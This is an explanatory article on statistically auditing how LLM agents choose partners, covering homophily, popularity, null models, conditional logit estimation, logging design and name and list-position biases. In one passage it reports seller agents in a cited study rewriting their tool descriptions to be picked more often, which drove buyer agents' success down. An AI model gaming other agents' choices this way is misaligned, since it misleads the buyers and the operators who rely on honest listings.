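# Auditing how AI agents choose their partners with statistical network models

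## Why counting ties does not show what agents prefer

AI agents built on large language models increasingly choose which other agents to work with. An agent here is a language model that software runs repeatedly in some environment, so that it can act on what it reads there. For decades, network researchers have studied how people make such choices. They have built statistical models to try to infer, from a record of who knows whom, what made people pick each other. The same models can be used to audit whether an agent picks others because they resemble it, are already popular or have a high rank, or only because the software happened to show them to it.

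An orchestrating agent, which splits a job into parts and delegates some of them, chooses a partner for each part it delegates. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents a tool for calling any of 11 models from seven vendors and let them choose which to call. In a marketplace, an agent pays the partner it chooses. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one on 30 June 2026 where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). In one half of it, agents post work, look for a suitable agent and pay on delivery, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). On social platforms, agents choose whom to follow or answer. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) studied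 a year of activity by some 70,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a site like X whose accounts are all chatbots. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) counted 161,320 reply ties among 17,417 agents on Moltbook, a forum for agents, in early February 2026.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents are beginning to transact at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight, and that inequality may grow as this happens. Operators of particular systems have more concrete concerns. One is that capable agents may end up without work. In a testbed of 100 agents, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) found in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* that under some role prompts weaker models took the central positions while stronger ones stayed at the edge.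 Interactions may also concentrate on a few agents, as on Moltbook, where a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. In a mixed group, agents may sort themselves by label. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran cooperative tasks with agents from several model families, and the groups' success rate fell from 96% to 81% when the agents could see one another's family.

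Counting ties is enough to notice any of these patterns, but it does not show what causes them, which an operator needs to know to change them.

### Ties and the tendencies behind them

A tie is a recorded link from one agent to another, such as a follow, a hire or a message. Ties are directed unless stated otherwise, so if agent A follows agent B, B following A would be a separate tie. The agent making the choice is the chooser, and the agents it could pick are candidates. The candidates that the software shows the chooser form its choice set. Several tendencies can make a chooser more likely to pick one candidate than another.

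| Tendency | What raises a candidate's chance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | Similarity to the chooser | An agent running on one vendor's model hires agents running on the same vendor's models, though others are as good |
| Reciprocity | An existing tie from the candidate to the chooser | An agent follows back an account that followed it last week |
| Popularity effect | Ties that many others have already made to the candidate | An agent hires the code reviewer with 40 past clients over an equally good one with two |
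| Status effect | A visible rank, whatever the candidate's number of ties | An agent writes first to the "lead planner", which no other agent has contacted yet |
| Triadic closure | A contact that chooser and candidate share | An agent hires the translator that its regular editor uses |

Here, homophily means a preference for similar candidates, though many authors also use the word for the mere fact that tied agents resemble each other. Assortativity measures that resemblance. For a numerical trait, it is the correlation, across all ties, between the chooser's value and the value of the agent it chose. Fadaei and colleagues, for instance, scored each agent's posts every week from masculine-coded to feminine-coded language, and correlated the follower's score with the score of the account it followed. An assortativity of 1 means that agents always choose similar agents, 0 means that the trait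 and the ties are unrelated, and a negative value means that agents tend to choose dissimilar ones.

Here, an agent prefers a trait if, between two candidates who differ only in that trait, it more often picks the one that has it. This implies nothing about what the model wants, and the pattern can disappear when the setting changes. For example, Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that the large effect of a bare group label collapsed once agents could keep the points they were handing out.

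### One figure with three explanations

In a hypothetical network of 100 agents, 50 come from model family A and 50 from model family B, and each agent makes 20 ties. Of the 2,000 ties, 1,200 (60%) stay within a family. Each agent has 99 possible partners, 49 of them from its own family, so choosing partners at random would give an expected within-family share of 49/99, or 49.5%. Gao and colleagues calculate the share expected by chance in the same way, as (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) for a vendor with *k* models in a pool of *N*. With the families coded as 0 and 1, the assortativity is 0.2.

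The obvious explanation is that the agents prefer their own family, and it may be correct. Suppose each agent sees all 99 others, 49 from its own family and 50 from the other, and is 1.53 times as likely to choose any given candidate from its own family as one from the other. The chance that its first choice is from its own family is then (49 × 1.53) / (49 × 1.53 + 50), or 60%. To keep that share over 20 choices, the preference has to be slightly stronger, about 1.6, because the agent uses up candidates from its own family faster.

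Agents can form most of their ties within their own family even when they take no notice of families. In this version of the example, the operator launches the two families separately and links each agent to one other agent of its family, so that each family forms a ring. Each agent then closes triangles by making four ties to contacts of its contacts. These ties also stay within the family, because no tie connects the two families yet. The agents make their remaining 15 ties at random among the 94 candidates they have left, of whom 44 are from their own family. That adds about seven within-family ties, for a total of 12 out of 20, or 60%. With only the operator's initial links and 19 random choices per agent, the share would have been 51.5%, and triadic closure accounts for the difference.

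Ties in real networks probably reflect both closure and some true preference. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018) combines the two in a small mathematical model tuned to data on human friendship and communication. In that model, closure can greatly amplify even a slight preference for similar others. A high within-family share is therefore poor evidence of a strong preference, even where some preference exists.

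The figure can also come from the choice sets. Suppose a search tool shows each chooser ten candidates at a time and ranks them by similarity of profile, so that on average six of the ten come from the chooser's own family. An agent that picks at random from these lists will make 60% of its ties within the family because of the search tool, not because of any preference. Uneven exposure occurs in research as well as in products. The software that runs Zhang and Krishnamurthy's testbed brings agents together partly according to how prominent their type already is, so prominence there reflects exposure as well as choice. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, avoided the problem in what they call an algorithm audit by drawing each list of 10 or 50 candidates at random. Even then, the order of a list may matter.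 When *Advertising to Agents* (2026) presented models with pairs of identical tool listings, one model picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude favoured the second.

The three explanations call for different fixes. If the agents prefer their own family, the operator can hide the family labels, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend. Hiding them would not stop a search tool from listing similar profiles, and would do little about triangles that formed because of how the operator launched the system.

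### What a null model rules out

The usual next step is to test whether chance could explain the pattern by comparing the network with a null model, a randomised version that keeps some of the network's features and scrambles the rest. The analyst generates many such versions, computes the measure of interest in each, and checks whether the observed value falls outside their range.

Del Giudice and colleagues leave the ties in place and reassign the family names at random, keeping each group's size. Hou and Ji instead rewire the ties at random while preserving each agent's number of outgoing and incoming ties. A simple way to do this is to take two ties, say from A to B and from C to D, swap their ends so that A points to D and C to B, and repeat until little of the original pattern is left. Fixing these numbers matters when a few agents have most of the ties, because that imbalance alone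 can produce patterns that look like social structure. Fadaei and colleagues use two null models of this kind, the stricter of which also preserves how agents with many ties connect to agents with few.

In the example, if every agent picked its 20 partners at random, the number of within-family ties would average 990, with a standard deviation of about 20. The observed 1,200 is about ten standard deviations higher. The resulting small p-value rules out random choice among all candidates, but it does not show whether a preference, closed triangles or slanted choice sets produced the extra ties.

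Holding more fixed can improve a null model. Given a log of the candidates each agent saw when choosing, the analyst can redraw every choice at random from those candidates. If the search tool caused the pattern, the redrawn networks also come out at 60% and the excess disappears. If agents saw every candidate, the excess remains, and the analyst still can't separate preference from closure. Fixing the number of triangles as well overcorrects. Agents that prefer their own family form clusters, which contain many triangles, so a null model that preserves the triangles also preserves part of the preference the auditor is looking for.

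The Chirper.ai data show that the gap between a pattern and a preference occurs in practice. Assortativity by gendered language was positive in every week of the year, far above both null models, yet when Fadaei and colleagues modelled the new ties alone, agents favoured similar accounts in the first eight weeks and showed a weak preference for dissimilar ones in weeks 17 to 32. Old ties stay in a follow network after the preference that created them has gone. On such a platform agents may also come to write like the accounts they follow, in which case the tie precedes the similarity. (A model family cannot drift in this way, which makes the worked example simpler than many real audits.)

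### Two models from the study of human networks

The auditor needs a method that weighs several tendencies against each other at once. An exponential random graph model, or ERGM, does this for a whole network. It gives each network that could have formed among the same agents a probability, based on how many patterns such as ties, mutual ties, within-family ties and triangles it contains. Each pattern has a weight, and fitting the model means adjusting the weights until the simulated networks contain, on average, as many of each pattern as the observed one. A positive weight on within-family ties means that the observed network has more of them than expected from the other patterns in the model. The separable temporal ERGM, a version for successive networks, models the formation and the ending of ties separately, and the Chirper.ai result on new ties comes from the formation part. Much of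 the ERGM literature concerns people, and *Forge* (2026), which describes an AI system for specifying these models, cites work on adolescents' social networks.

A stochastic actor-oriented model (SAOM) takes two or more snapshots of a network, called waves, and reconstructs how each could have turned into the next. It assumes that actors occasionally get a chance to add one tie, drop one or change nothing. The likelihood of each option depends on the network patterns it would create and the weight the model gives to each pattern. *Co-evolution of the global research collaboration network and the performance of nations* (2026) applies a SAOM to scientific collaboration, with 172 countries as the actors. The fitting procedure simulates many possible paths between waves and adjusts the weights until the simulated statistics match the observed ones. A SAOM can also model changes in actors' traits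 alongside changes in their ties, which helps separate choosing similar partners from growing similar to them.

Researchers built both models for data about people, which usually doesn't record the options a person passed over. A school survey, for example, asks pupils to name their friends, perhaps once a term, but doesn't record which other classmates they considered. In their standard form, both models therefore assume that every actor could have chosen any other. If an analyst fitted either model to the ties that the search tool produced, without specifying who could have met whom, the results would show homophily in agents that have none. The software that assembles each agent's choice set can log this information.

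## Designing the simulated society and logging each choice

An auditor who builds a society of agents, instead of studying a live platform, controls which candidates each chooser sees and can record all of them. Some of the less obvious design decisions, such as how agents get their names, can produce patterns that look like social preferences.

### How many agents and how many runs

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert grew each network from four agents to 1,500 and repeated every experiment 30 times. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) used only 50 agents and ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. The agents had no task and could post, send messages or join groups as they liked.

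A larger society supplies more choices to analyse, but the agents in a run react to one another, so even a very large run records only one possible history. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs one after another from a list of 48 that showed how many recommendations each song already had. They ran 16 such worlds of 720 agents for each of 13 models. Worlds with the same model, songs and display ended up with different hits. In all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the later ones better than the songs' own appeal did, as measured in a separate world where agents saw no counts. The study didn't involve choosing partners, but an agent that sees how many clients each candidate already has is in a similar position.

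Repeated runs also give the margin of error. If the share of ties within a family varies between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, ten runs estimate the average to within about 2.1 points, and 30 runs to within about 1.1. In the ten worlds of Alisch and colleagues, 32 of 37 measures were stable from run to run. The five that were not included assortativity and regional homophily, which auditors of partner choice would want to report. This is probably partly because both were weak in those worlds and the researchers judged stability relative to the average. Some questions need more runs than others. The tendency of the same two agents to pair up again was detectable with ten worlds but not with five.

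In the example of 100 agents making 20 ties each, ten runs produce 20,000 choices. If the budget allows more, adding runs is usually better than adding agents.

### What agents carry and what choosers see

Agents can differ in model family, role, model tier, reputation score or whole persona. The auditor should assign as many of these attributes as possible at random and independently of each other. If every planner also runs on the strongest model, the auditor can't separate a preference for planners from a preference for strong models. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert avoided this problem by giving agents one two-valued attribute at a time, such as liberal or conservative, but that design can't show which attribute matters more when two conflict. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose between hotels with ten attributes each, and redrew six of them, including the price, every time a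 hotel appeared. An auditor can redraw an agent's displayed reputation score in the same way.

An auditor can randomly assign the family label that choosers see, but not a model's actual family. Half of the family A agents then appear as A and half as B. If choosers follow the label, they are responding to the name. If they still choose their own family when it is mislabeled, something in how those agents write or work must reveal it.

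The most controlled way to present candidates is a list with their attributes, because the auditor then knows the choice set exactly. The drawback is that a short list of labels gives the chooser little else to go on. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found strong homophily with such lists, whereas the freely mixing agents of Alisch and colleagues showed no preference for their own region and only weak similarity in personality. Alisch and colleagues attribute the contrast to the lists. It is suggestive, but the two studies also used different models and different attributes. The sensible choice is probably whichever format the agents will meet in use: lists for a marketplace, and at least some free contact for a social platform. (A recommender that filters the candidates needs separate treatment.)

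Tie counts are worth showing in some runs and hiding in others. When the counts are hidden, agents can't favour a candidate for its popularity unless they learn of it some other way, so any concentration that remains needs another explanation. The order of the list should not depend on the counts. In the song experiment, showing counts shifted choices away from those of agents who saw none, and in 12 of the 13 models this shift was on average 65% larger when the songs were sorted by popularity than when they were in random order.

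Agents can seek out their contacts' contacts only if they can see who is tied to whom. Showing every candidate's full neighbourhood makes the prompt very long, but it can be shortened by listing only the contacts that the chooser and each candidate share. How much the model sees at once can change the result. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues, 2026) generated friendships among the same 50 personas with four kinds of prompt. Political affiliation was usually the strongest basis for ties when the model chose for one persona at a time, from the whole roster or from a small neighbourhood, and when it revised the network in rounds. Age was usually the strongest when the model wrote out everyone's ties at once. An audit should avoid generating all ties at once, because that format has no individual choosers. Prompt wording can also change the result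 and needs its own test before deployment.

### How ties form and end

Asking an agent for several partners at once takes fewer calls to the model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked each new agent for two, three or five. But the picks may depend on each other, since an agent that wants a varied team may choose its second member to balance the first. There are 120 ways to pick three candidates from ten, and the answer doesn't show how the agent arrived at one of them. If the agent instead picks one partner, sees the updated list and picks again, each pick is a separate choice from a known set. This also fits the SAOM, which assumes that agents change one tie at a time.

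Some ties, such as follows, need only one agent's decision, while ties that require consent reflect two. Suppose that agents in the two-family example ignore family when proposing ties, so that about half of their proposals stay within it. If recipients accept 75% of proposals from their own family and 50% of the rest, 60% of the resulting ties are within-family. The log therefore has to record proposals and replies separately, including refusals.

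The log also has to record who made each choice. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's testbed, one agent writes a message to win over another, and the recipient sets the strength of the tie. A strong tie from A to B thus reflects B's opinion of A, and an analyst who treated A as the chooser would attribute the preference to the wrong agent.

Another way to handle consent is to have agents rank the candidates and let a central algorithm form the pairs. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several such matching procedures with free negotiation. The procedures generally produced more stable and efficient matches, and under two of them agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had. A full ranking gives the auditor more information than a single pick, but this setup is realistic only if the deployed system will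 also match agents by their rankings.

If agents can't drop ties, the final network mixes current preferences with outdated ones, as the follow network on Chirper.ai did. Letting them drop ties adds a second decision to the log, in which the agent chooses which of its existing ties to drop, if any. A cap on the number of ties makes both decisions more informative, because an agent that can connect to everyone doesn't have to choose. A tie based on messages has no formal end, so the auditor needs a rule for when it lapses. Alisch and colleagues tracked contact hour by hour and counted a pair as lasting once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row.

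### Memory and the spacing of waves

Without memory, each choice depends only on the prompt, the model and chance, which makes the analysis much simpler. But an agent without memory can reciprocate only if the prompt tells it who has already chosen it. It also can't remember that a job went well and return to that partner. Returning to known partners appears to be common where agents can do it. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lai and colleagues that simulated a cocktail party of ten agents over 30 rounds. Agents invited each other to talk, and either side could end the conversation. They tended to go back to the same partners instead of meeting new ones.

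If agents have memory, the auditor has to treat its contents as part of the agent. Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between agents with different personas, and the recipients' personality test scores moved about 60% of the way towards those of the agents whose memories they had received. Two agents with identical attributes in the log may therefore choose differently because they have had different experiences since the start. Saving a copy of each agent's memory at every wave lets the auditor see these differences. Any extra questions are also best put to the copies, since questions put to the running agents could end up in their memories and affect later choices.

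If the log records the time of every choice, the auditor can later divide it into waves at any spacing and check how much an analysis would lose on a real platform that provides only occasional snapshots. In the ten worlds, pairs that had been talking for less than seven hours fell silent in the next hour more than half of the time, and silent pairs rarely resumed. Daily snapshots would have missed most of these contacts. The agents also had far more contacts in the first hours than later, so waves should be closer together at the start.

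### What to log

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Chooser | A permanent ID, the agent's attributes and the state of its memory |
| Choice set | Every candidate, in the order shown, with both the displayed name and the permanent ID |
| Visible information | The exact prompt, including any attributes, tie counts, shared contacts and messages |
| Choice | The candidate picked, or none; for ties that need consent, also the reply |
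| Stated reason | The agent's explanation, which it gives after choosing |
| Time | When the list appeared, when each proposal arrived and when the agent chose |
| Model version | The exact version, not just the product name |
| Sampling settings | The temperature and any other setting that affects how random the output is |

A single hire can take several log entries to record. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, agents acting for customers searched for businesses, messaged some of them, received proposals and paid for one. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses in the search results. The agent's own earlier choices had therefore made the choice set at the moment of payment much smaller than the list of search results.

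The model's version number is easy to overlook. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested which of several equivalent tools a model would call, and found unusually erratic results for DeepSeek on some tasks. The study had accessed DeepSeek through a general address that always serves the latest version, and the provider had updated the model between runs without notice. Switching to a smaller model in the same family can also change the results. In the friendship study, networks from GPT-4.1 and its smallest variant differed on about a fifth of all possible ties, roughly twice the difference between GPT-4.1 and the middle-sized variant.

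At a temperature of zero, a model tends to give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt adds almost no information. Kireyev used a temperature of zero but varied the hotels. Blankenstein and colleagues found that raising the temperature made lopsided preferences somewhat less extreme, so the strength of a preference can only be compared between agents with the same settings.

An agent's stated reasons can suggest what to test next, but they are weak evidence of what caused its choice. Blankenstein and colleagues let models reason briefly before picking a tool. On a first inspection, the models often gave no explicit reason for preferring that tool over the others. Asking for reasons before the choice may also change it.

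### Names that attract ties

*Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023) describes a naming problem in an early experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Agents joined a network one at a time, and each picked a fixed number of partners from a list of all existing members. Each member had a random three-character name, and the list order changed at every step. The researchers varied whether the list showed each member's tie count and whether names stayed the same.

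| | Tie counts shown | Tie counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names fixed | A handful of agents received almost all ties | Ties were still very uneven, and even late arrivals could become hubs |
| Names reshuffled at each step | Ties were uneven, as in human online networks, and older agents had more | The network looked random |

When names were fixed and counts were hidden, agents couldn't see who was popular, but some members still collected far more ties than others because the model favoured certain combinations of letters in names. Someone with only the finished network could easily have mistaken this for a popularity effect.

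Reshuffling the names works because a name the model tends to pick belongs to a different agent at each step, so no agent keeps the advantage. The software tracks each agent by a permanent ID. In a society with memory, however, reshuffled names would stop agents from recognising their partners. A workable compromise is to assign each chooser its own random set of names for the others and keep that set fixed. One agent may know a candidate as "kfe" while another knows it as "tqb". If agents discuss each other, the software has to translate the names in their messages.

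Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling the descriptions of tools generally shifted choices more than scrambling their names. If agents write their own profiles, the wording can therefore attract ties too. A standard template avoids this.

### Positions in a list

Randomising the order of candidates removes the advantage of a good position in much the same way. Suppose a chooser sees two equally good candidates, one from each family, and picks whichever is listed first 86% of the time. This corresponds to the 72-point gap that *Advertising to Agents* reported for identical listings. If the software sorts candidates by family name, family A gets 86% of the choices and looks like the favourite. If the order is random, family A comes first half the time and gets 50% of the choices.

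The log still has to include the order, because the position effect also makes real preferences look weaker. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the chooser would pick its own family 60% of the time without any position effect, or 1.53 times as often as the other. If position multiplies the odds as before, the own-family candidate wins about 90% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, which averages to only 55%. To recover the full preference, the analyst includes list position in the model, as Kireyev did after showing every pair of hotels in both orders. Blankenstein and colleagues rotated each list of five tools so that every tool came first once. Random orders gave very similar results, and they need far fewer calls for long lists.

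How much position matters depends on the model. Bansal and colleagues presented three identical businesses in varying order, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B picked the third business 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors. In the hotel study, five of the 28 models took the first option in 88% to 100% of cases, whatever the hotels were like. Randomising the order can't make up for this in an audit, because such a model's choices contain hardly any information about its preferences. Before estimating anything, Kireyev therefore excluded models that picked the first option more than 85% or less than 15% of the time.

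Position also matters more when there is little else to decide by. In *Advertising to Agents*, the gap vanished when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language that the task required. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), seller agents kept rewriting their tools' descriptions to get chosen more often. With one of the five seller models, the descriptions became so similar that buyers fell back on list position, and on Amazon data their success rate dropped from 89% to about 30%. Position effects also tend to be strongest when candidates differ in only one attribute, as they often do in an audit. Auditors can check for these effects by measuring how often choosers take the first of ten candidates, which should be about 10% of the time if they ignore position. They should repeat the check throughout the run, since profiles can converge over time.

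### The first proposal to arrive

Response speed had a much larger effect than list position in most of the models that Bansal and colleagues tested. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Some agents accepted the first offer every time, without waiting for another. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait to compare offers, but an auditor can't assume that they do.

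Shuffling names and lists does not remove the advantage of answering quickly, because the fastest candidate's proposal may be the only one there when the chooser decides. Speed is also likely to be related to the attributes under study. Small models usually answer faster than large ones, and two model families may run on servers of different speeds. Choosers that take the first proposal to arrive could then appear to prefer low-tier agents or one family.

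The software can keep reply speed from affecting the choice by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together in random order. To measure the effect of speed instead, it can deliver proposals one at a time at random times, all after even the slowest candidate has had time to reply. Adding a random delay to each reply is not enough, because faster candidates' proposals would still tend to arrive earlier. When proposals are delivered one at a time, the log should record each arrival as a decision in which the chooser can accept one of the proposals received so far or keep waiting.

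## Estimating preferences from logged choices

With a complete log, the auditor knows which candidates each chooser turned down, information that researchers who study people rarely have. The first model to fit is the simplest one that uses this information, the conditional logit. It takes the choices one at a time and compares the candidate that the chooser picked with the others on the same list, without modeling the network as a whole.

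### How the model works

The model gives each candidate a score *u*, which is a weighted sum of its features *x*:

*u* = θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + …

The chance that the chooser picks candidate *j* from a list of *n* depends on how that candidate's score compares with the others:

*P*(*j*) = exp(*u*ⱼ) / [exp(*u*₁) + exp(*u*₂) + … + exp(*u*ₙ)]

A feature can describe the candidate alone, such as its reputation score or list position, or its relation to the chooser. For homophily, *x* can be 1 if the two belong to the same family and 0 if not. For reciprocity, it is 1 if the candidate already has a tie to the chooser. The auditor estimates the weights θ, also called coefficients. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies a candidate's odds against any other candidate by exp(θ), so a weight of zero means the feature makes no difference. If agents are 1.53 times as likely to choose a candidate from their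 own family as an otherwise identical one from another family, the homophily weight is 0.43.

To fit the model, software computes the probability of each logged choice under a trial set of weights and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. It then adjusts the weights until this total, the log-likelihood, is as high as possible. The fitted model's predictions match the log on average. For example, if 60% of the logged picks were within the family, the model also predicts 60%.

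The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice sets. In the two-family example, the search tool's lists average 60% own-family candidates, so random picks from them give a homophily weight of about zero. An analyst who ignored the lists and entered all 99 other agents as candidates would get a weight above 0.4 from the same ties.

The standard errors come from how steeply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak, with a steeper fall meaning more precise weights. This calculation assumes that the choices are independent once the model accounts for their features. Choices within a run may not be, so it is safer to also fit each run separately.

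The formula also assumes that the odds between two candidates don't depend on who else is on the list, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose an agent picks a planner over a reviewer 67% of the time. If the list gains a second, identical planner, the formula predicts that the agent will pick one of the planners 80% of the time. An agent that first decides to hire a planner, and then picks between the two, would still pick a planner 67% of the time. In a simulation, the auditor can test the assumption by adding duplicate candidates to some lists at random.

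### What the model showed about human networks

Overgoor, Benson and Ugander showed in *Choosing to Grow a Graph* (2018) that many familiar models of network growth are special cases of the conditional logit. In preferential attachment, for example, newcomers favour members who already have many ties. This is a conditional logit with one feature, the logarithm of each member's current number of ties. If that feature has a weight of 1, a member with twice as many ties as another is twice as likely to be chosen.

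Overgoor and colleagues applied the model to 20,000 decisions to follow someone on the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each decision, they compared the account that the user followed with 24 others drawn at random from those the user could have followed. Random sampling saves computation without biasing the weights, but in an audit the sample has to come from the candidates that the chooser saw. The popularity weight was 1.15 when the model included only popularity and reciprocity. It dropped to 0.72 when they added a feature for whether the user already followed someone who followed that account, which showed that much of the apparent popularity effect had come from shared contacts.

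Leaving out a feature can also hide part of another feature's effect. Among climatology papers, the weight on a paper's existing citations rose from 0.79 to 1.05 once the model included the paper's age. Agents that join a society early likewise have more time to collect ties, so an audit of a growing society should include how long each candidate has been there.

Candidates without any ties need special treatment because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Overgoor and colleagues set the logarithm to zero for accounts with no followers and added a separate yes/no feature for having any followers. They warn that the common shortcut of adding a small constant before taking the logarithm can give substantially different results.

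A weight that fits the data well may not describe how any single agent chooses. In one simulation, half of the choices followed popularity with a weight of 1 and the other half were random. The resulting network was hard to distinguish from one in which every choice followed popularity with a weight of 0.5. If agents differ in their preferences, an auditor can find the difference by estimating a separate weight for each agent or model family.

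### Language models choosing contacts

Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, fitted a conditional logit to language models' choices. They started from five real social networks: Facebook friendships at three American colleges (Caltech36, Swarthmore42 and UChicago30), phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts within a company (MobileD). For each person in their sample, they removed one contact at random. A language model playing that person then picked a contact from a list that included the removed one. The lists had 15 candidates in the college networks and five in the other two, and the prompt described each candidate's attributes and contacts.

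The analysis used the logarithms of three features: the candidate's number of contacts (popularity), the number of attributes it shared with the chooser (homophily), and the number of contacts they shared (triadic closure). Each cell below gives the weights for these features in that order. Papachristou and Yuan's preprint of the same title (2024) has the full set of coefficients.

| Model | Caltech36 | Swarthmore42 | UChicago30 | Andorra | MobileD |
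|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 / 0.65 / −0.06 | 0.19 / 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.48 / −0.02 | 0.53 / 0.21 / −0.24 | 1.06 / −0.94 / −0.02 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.34 / 2.13 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 2.22 / 0.57 | 0.27 / 2.22 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 3.47 / −0.09 | 1.38 / −0.85 / 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 / 1.95 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 1.62 / 0.65 | 0.23 / 2.00 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 3.45 / −0.22 | 0.42 / −1.84 / 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.36 / 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.78 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 1.94 / −0.15 | 0.71 / −2.44 / 1.13 |
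| Llama 3 70B | 0.28 / 2.43 / 0.84 | 0.39 / 2.31 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 2.57 / 0.32 | 0.38 / 3.92 / −0.04 | 1.04 / −0.36 / 0.71 |

Homophily usually had the largest weight in the college networks and Andorra. In the company, its weight was negative for every model, perhaps because models playing subordinates preferred managers. Popularity had a larger weight than homophily for three of the five models in the company and for GPT-3.5 in Andorra, so Papachristou and Yuan slightly overstate the result when they describe homophily as the most influential feature throughout.

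They also ran what amounts to a small randomised choice experiment. People and language models each chose from lists of three invented candidates, whose numbers of contacts and similarity to the chooser were drawn at random. Homophily was again positive when the chooser played a student and negative when it played an employee. Similar candidates are often more popular in an existing network, but they weren't in this experiment, so popularity can't explain the result. The features had the same order of importance for people and models, although the models' rankings varied much less between responses.

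### From coefficients to odds

For GPT-4o Mini on Caltech36, the weights of 0.34, 2.13 and 0.44 multiply a candidate's odds by about 1.4, 8.4 and 1.6 for each one-unit increase in the corresponding feature. The size of a unit is unclear. Papachristou and Yuan call their features standardised scores, which suggests that a unit is one standard deviation, but their methods section describes scaling each feature by its range and then taking the logarithm. If the scaling only divides, it doesn't affect the weights, and one unit is a 2.7-fold increase in the feature's original value.

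Doubling a candidate's number of contacts multiplies the odds of being chosen by 1.27, compared with 4.4 for shared attributes and 1.36 for shared contacts. Doublings are not equally common for all three features, because people's numbers of contacts can easily differ tenfold, while a profile lists only a few attributes. For this model, homophily still outweighs even a large difference in popularity. Having ten times as many contacts multiplies the odds by 2.2, while sharing four attributes instead of one multiplies them by 19.

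The triadic closure weights are harder to interpret. As written, the formula gives zero probability to a candidate who shares no contacts with the chooser, and Papachristou and Yuan don't explain how they handled these zeros. If they added a small constant, its size could have affected the result.

### When a recommender builds the list

Those coefficients come from lists that Papachristou and Yuan filled at random. They also tested lists built by a recommender, which used a model trained on the starting network to predict which pairs were likely to be tied. The recommender scored candidates by their shared attributes, shared contacts and numbers of contacts, and listed the highest scorers. With these lists, GPT-3.5's homophily weight on Caltech36 fell from 0.65 to 0.08, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.55 to 1.86 and Llama 3's from 2.43 to 4.13.

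If the conditional logit described these choices correctly, the weights would have stayed about the same, because the formula already accounts for who is on the list. The weights may have changed because a recommender that favours similar candidates leaves little variation in similarity within a list, which makes the estimate imprecise. The logarithm may also be the wrong scale. Random lists mostly contrast candidates who share few attributes with the chooser, and going from one shared attribute to two may not have the same effect as going from three to six. Or similarity may actually affect the models' choices differently when most candidates are similar, which would violate the independence assumption.

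Papachristou and Yuan conclude that the models' preferences are largely robust to how the list is built. Part of their evidence is a rank correlation showing that the three weights keep a similar order. But without ties, a rank correlation between two sets of three numbers can take only four values. It also ignores changes in size, so a homophily weight could lose most of its strength without changing the correlation.

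The length of the list may also matter. With the newer GPT-4.1 Mini, the homophily weight on Caltech36 rose from 2.74 with 50 random candidates to 3.23 with 100, and it also rose in the other four networks. An auditor should randomly assign the same agents lists of different kinds and lengths, and let the weights vary with both. If the deployed system will use a recommender, the weights from that recommender's lists matter most.

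### Problems in the coefficient table

The published article repeats three of the preprint's homophily weights for Caltech36 (0.65, 1.95 and 2.43) and moves the table to a supplement. The preprint's table appears to contain several errors, and the checks that reveal them are useful for any audit.

The GPT-4o Mini rows for Swarthmore42 and UChicago30 have identical coefficients and log-likelihoods (−1,899.09), which two different networks would almost never produce. A separate table reports marginal effects, which measure how much a feature changes the probability of a choice. Within a row, these effects should equal the coefficients times a common factor. They do for Swarthmore42 but not for UChicago30, so the UChicago30 row is probably a mistaken copy of the Swarthmore42 row.

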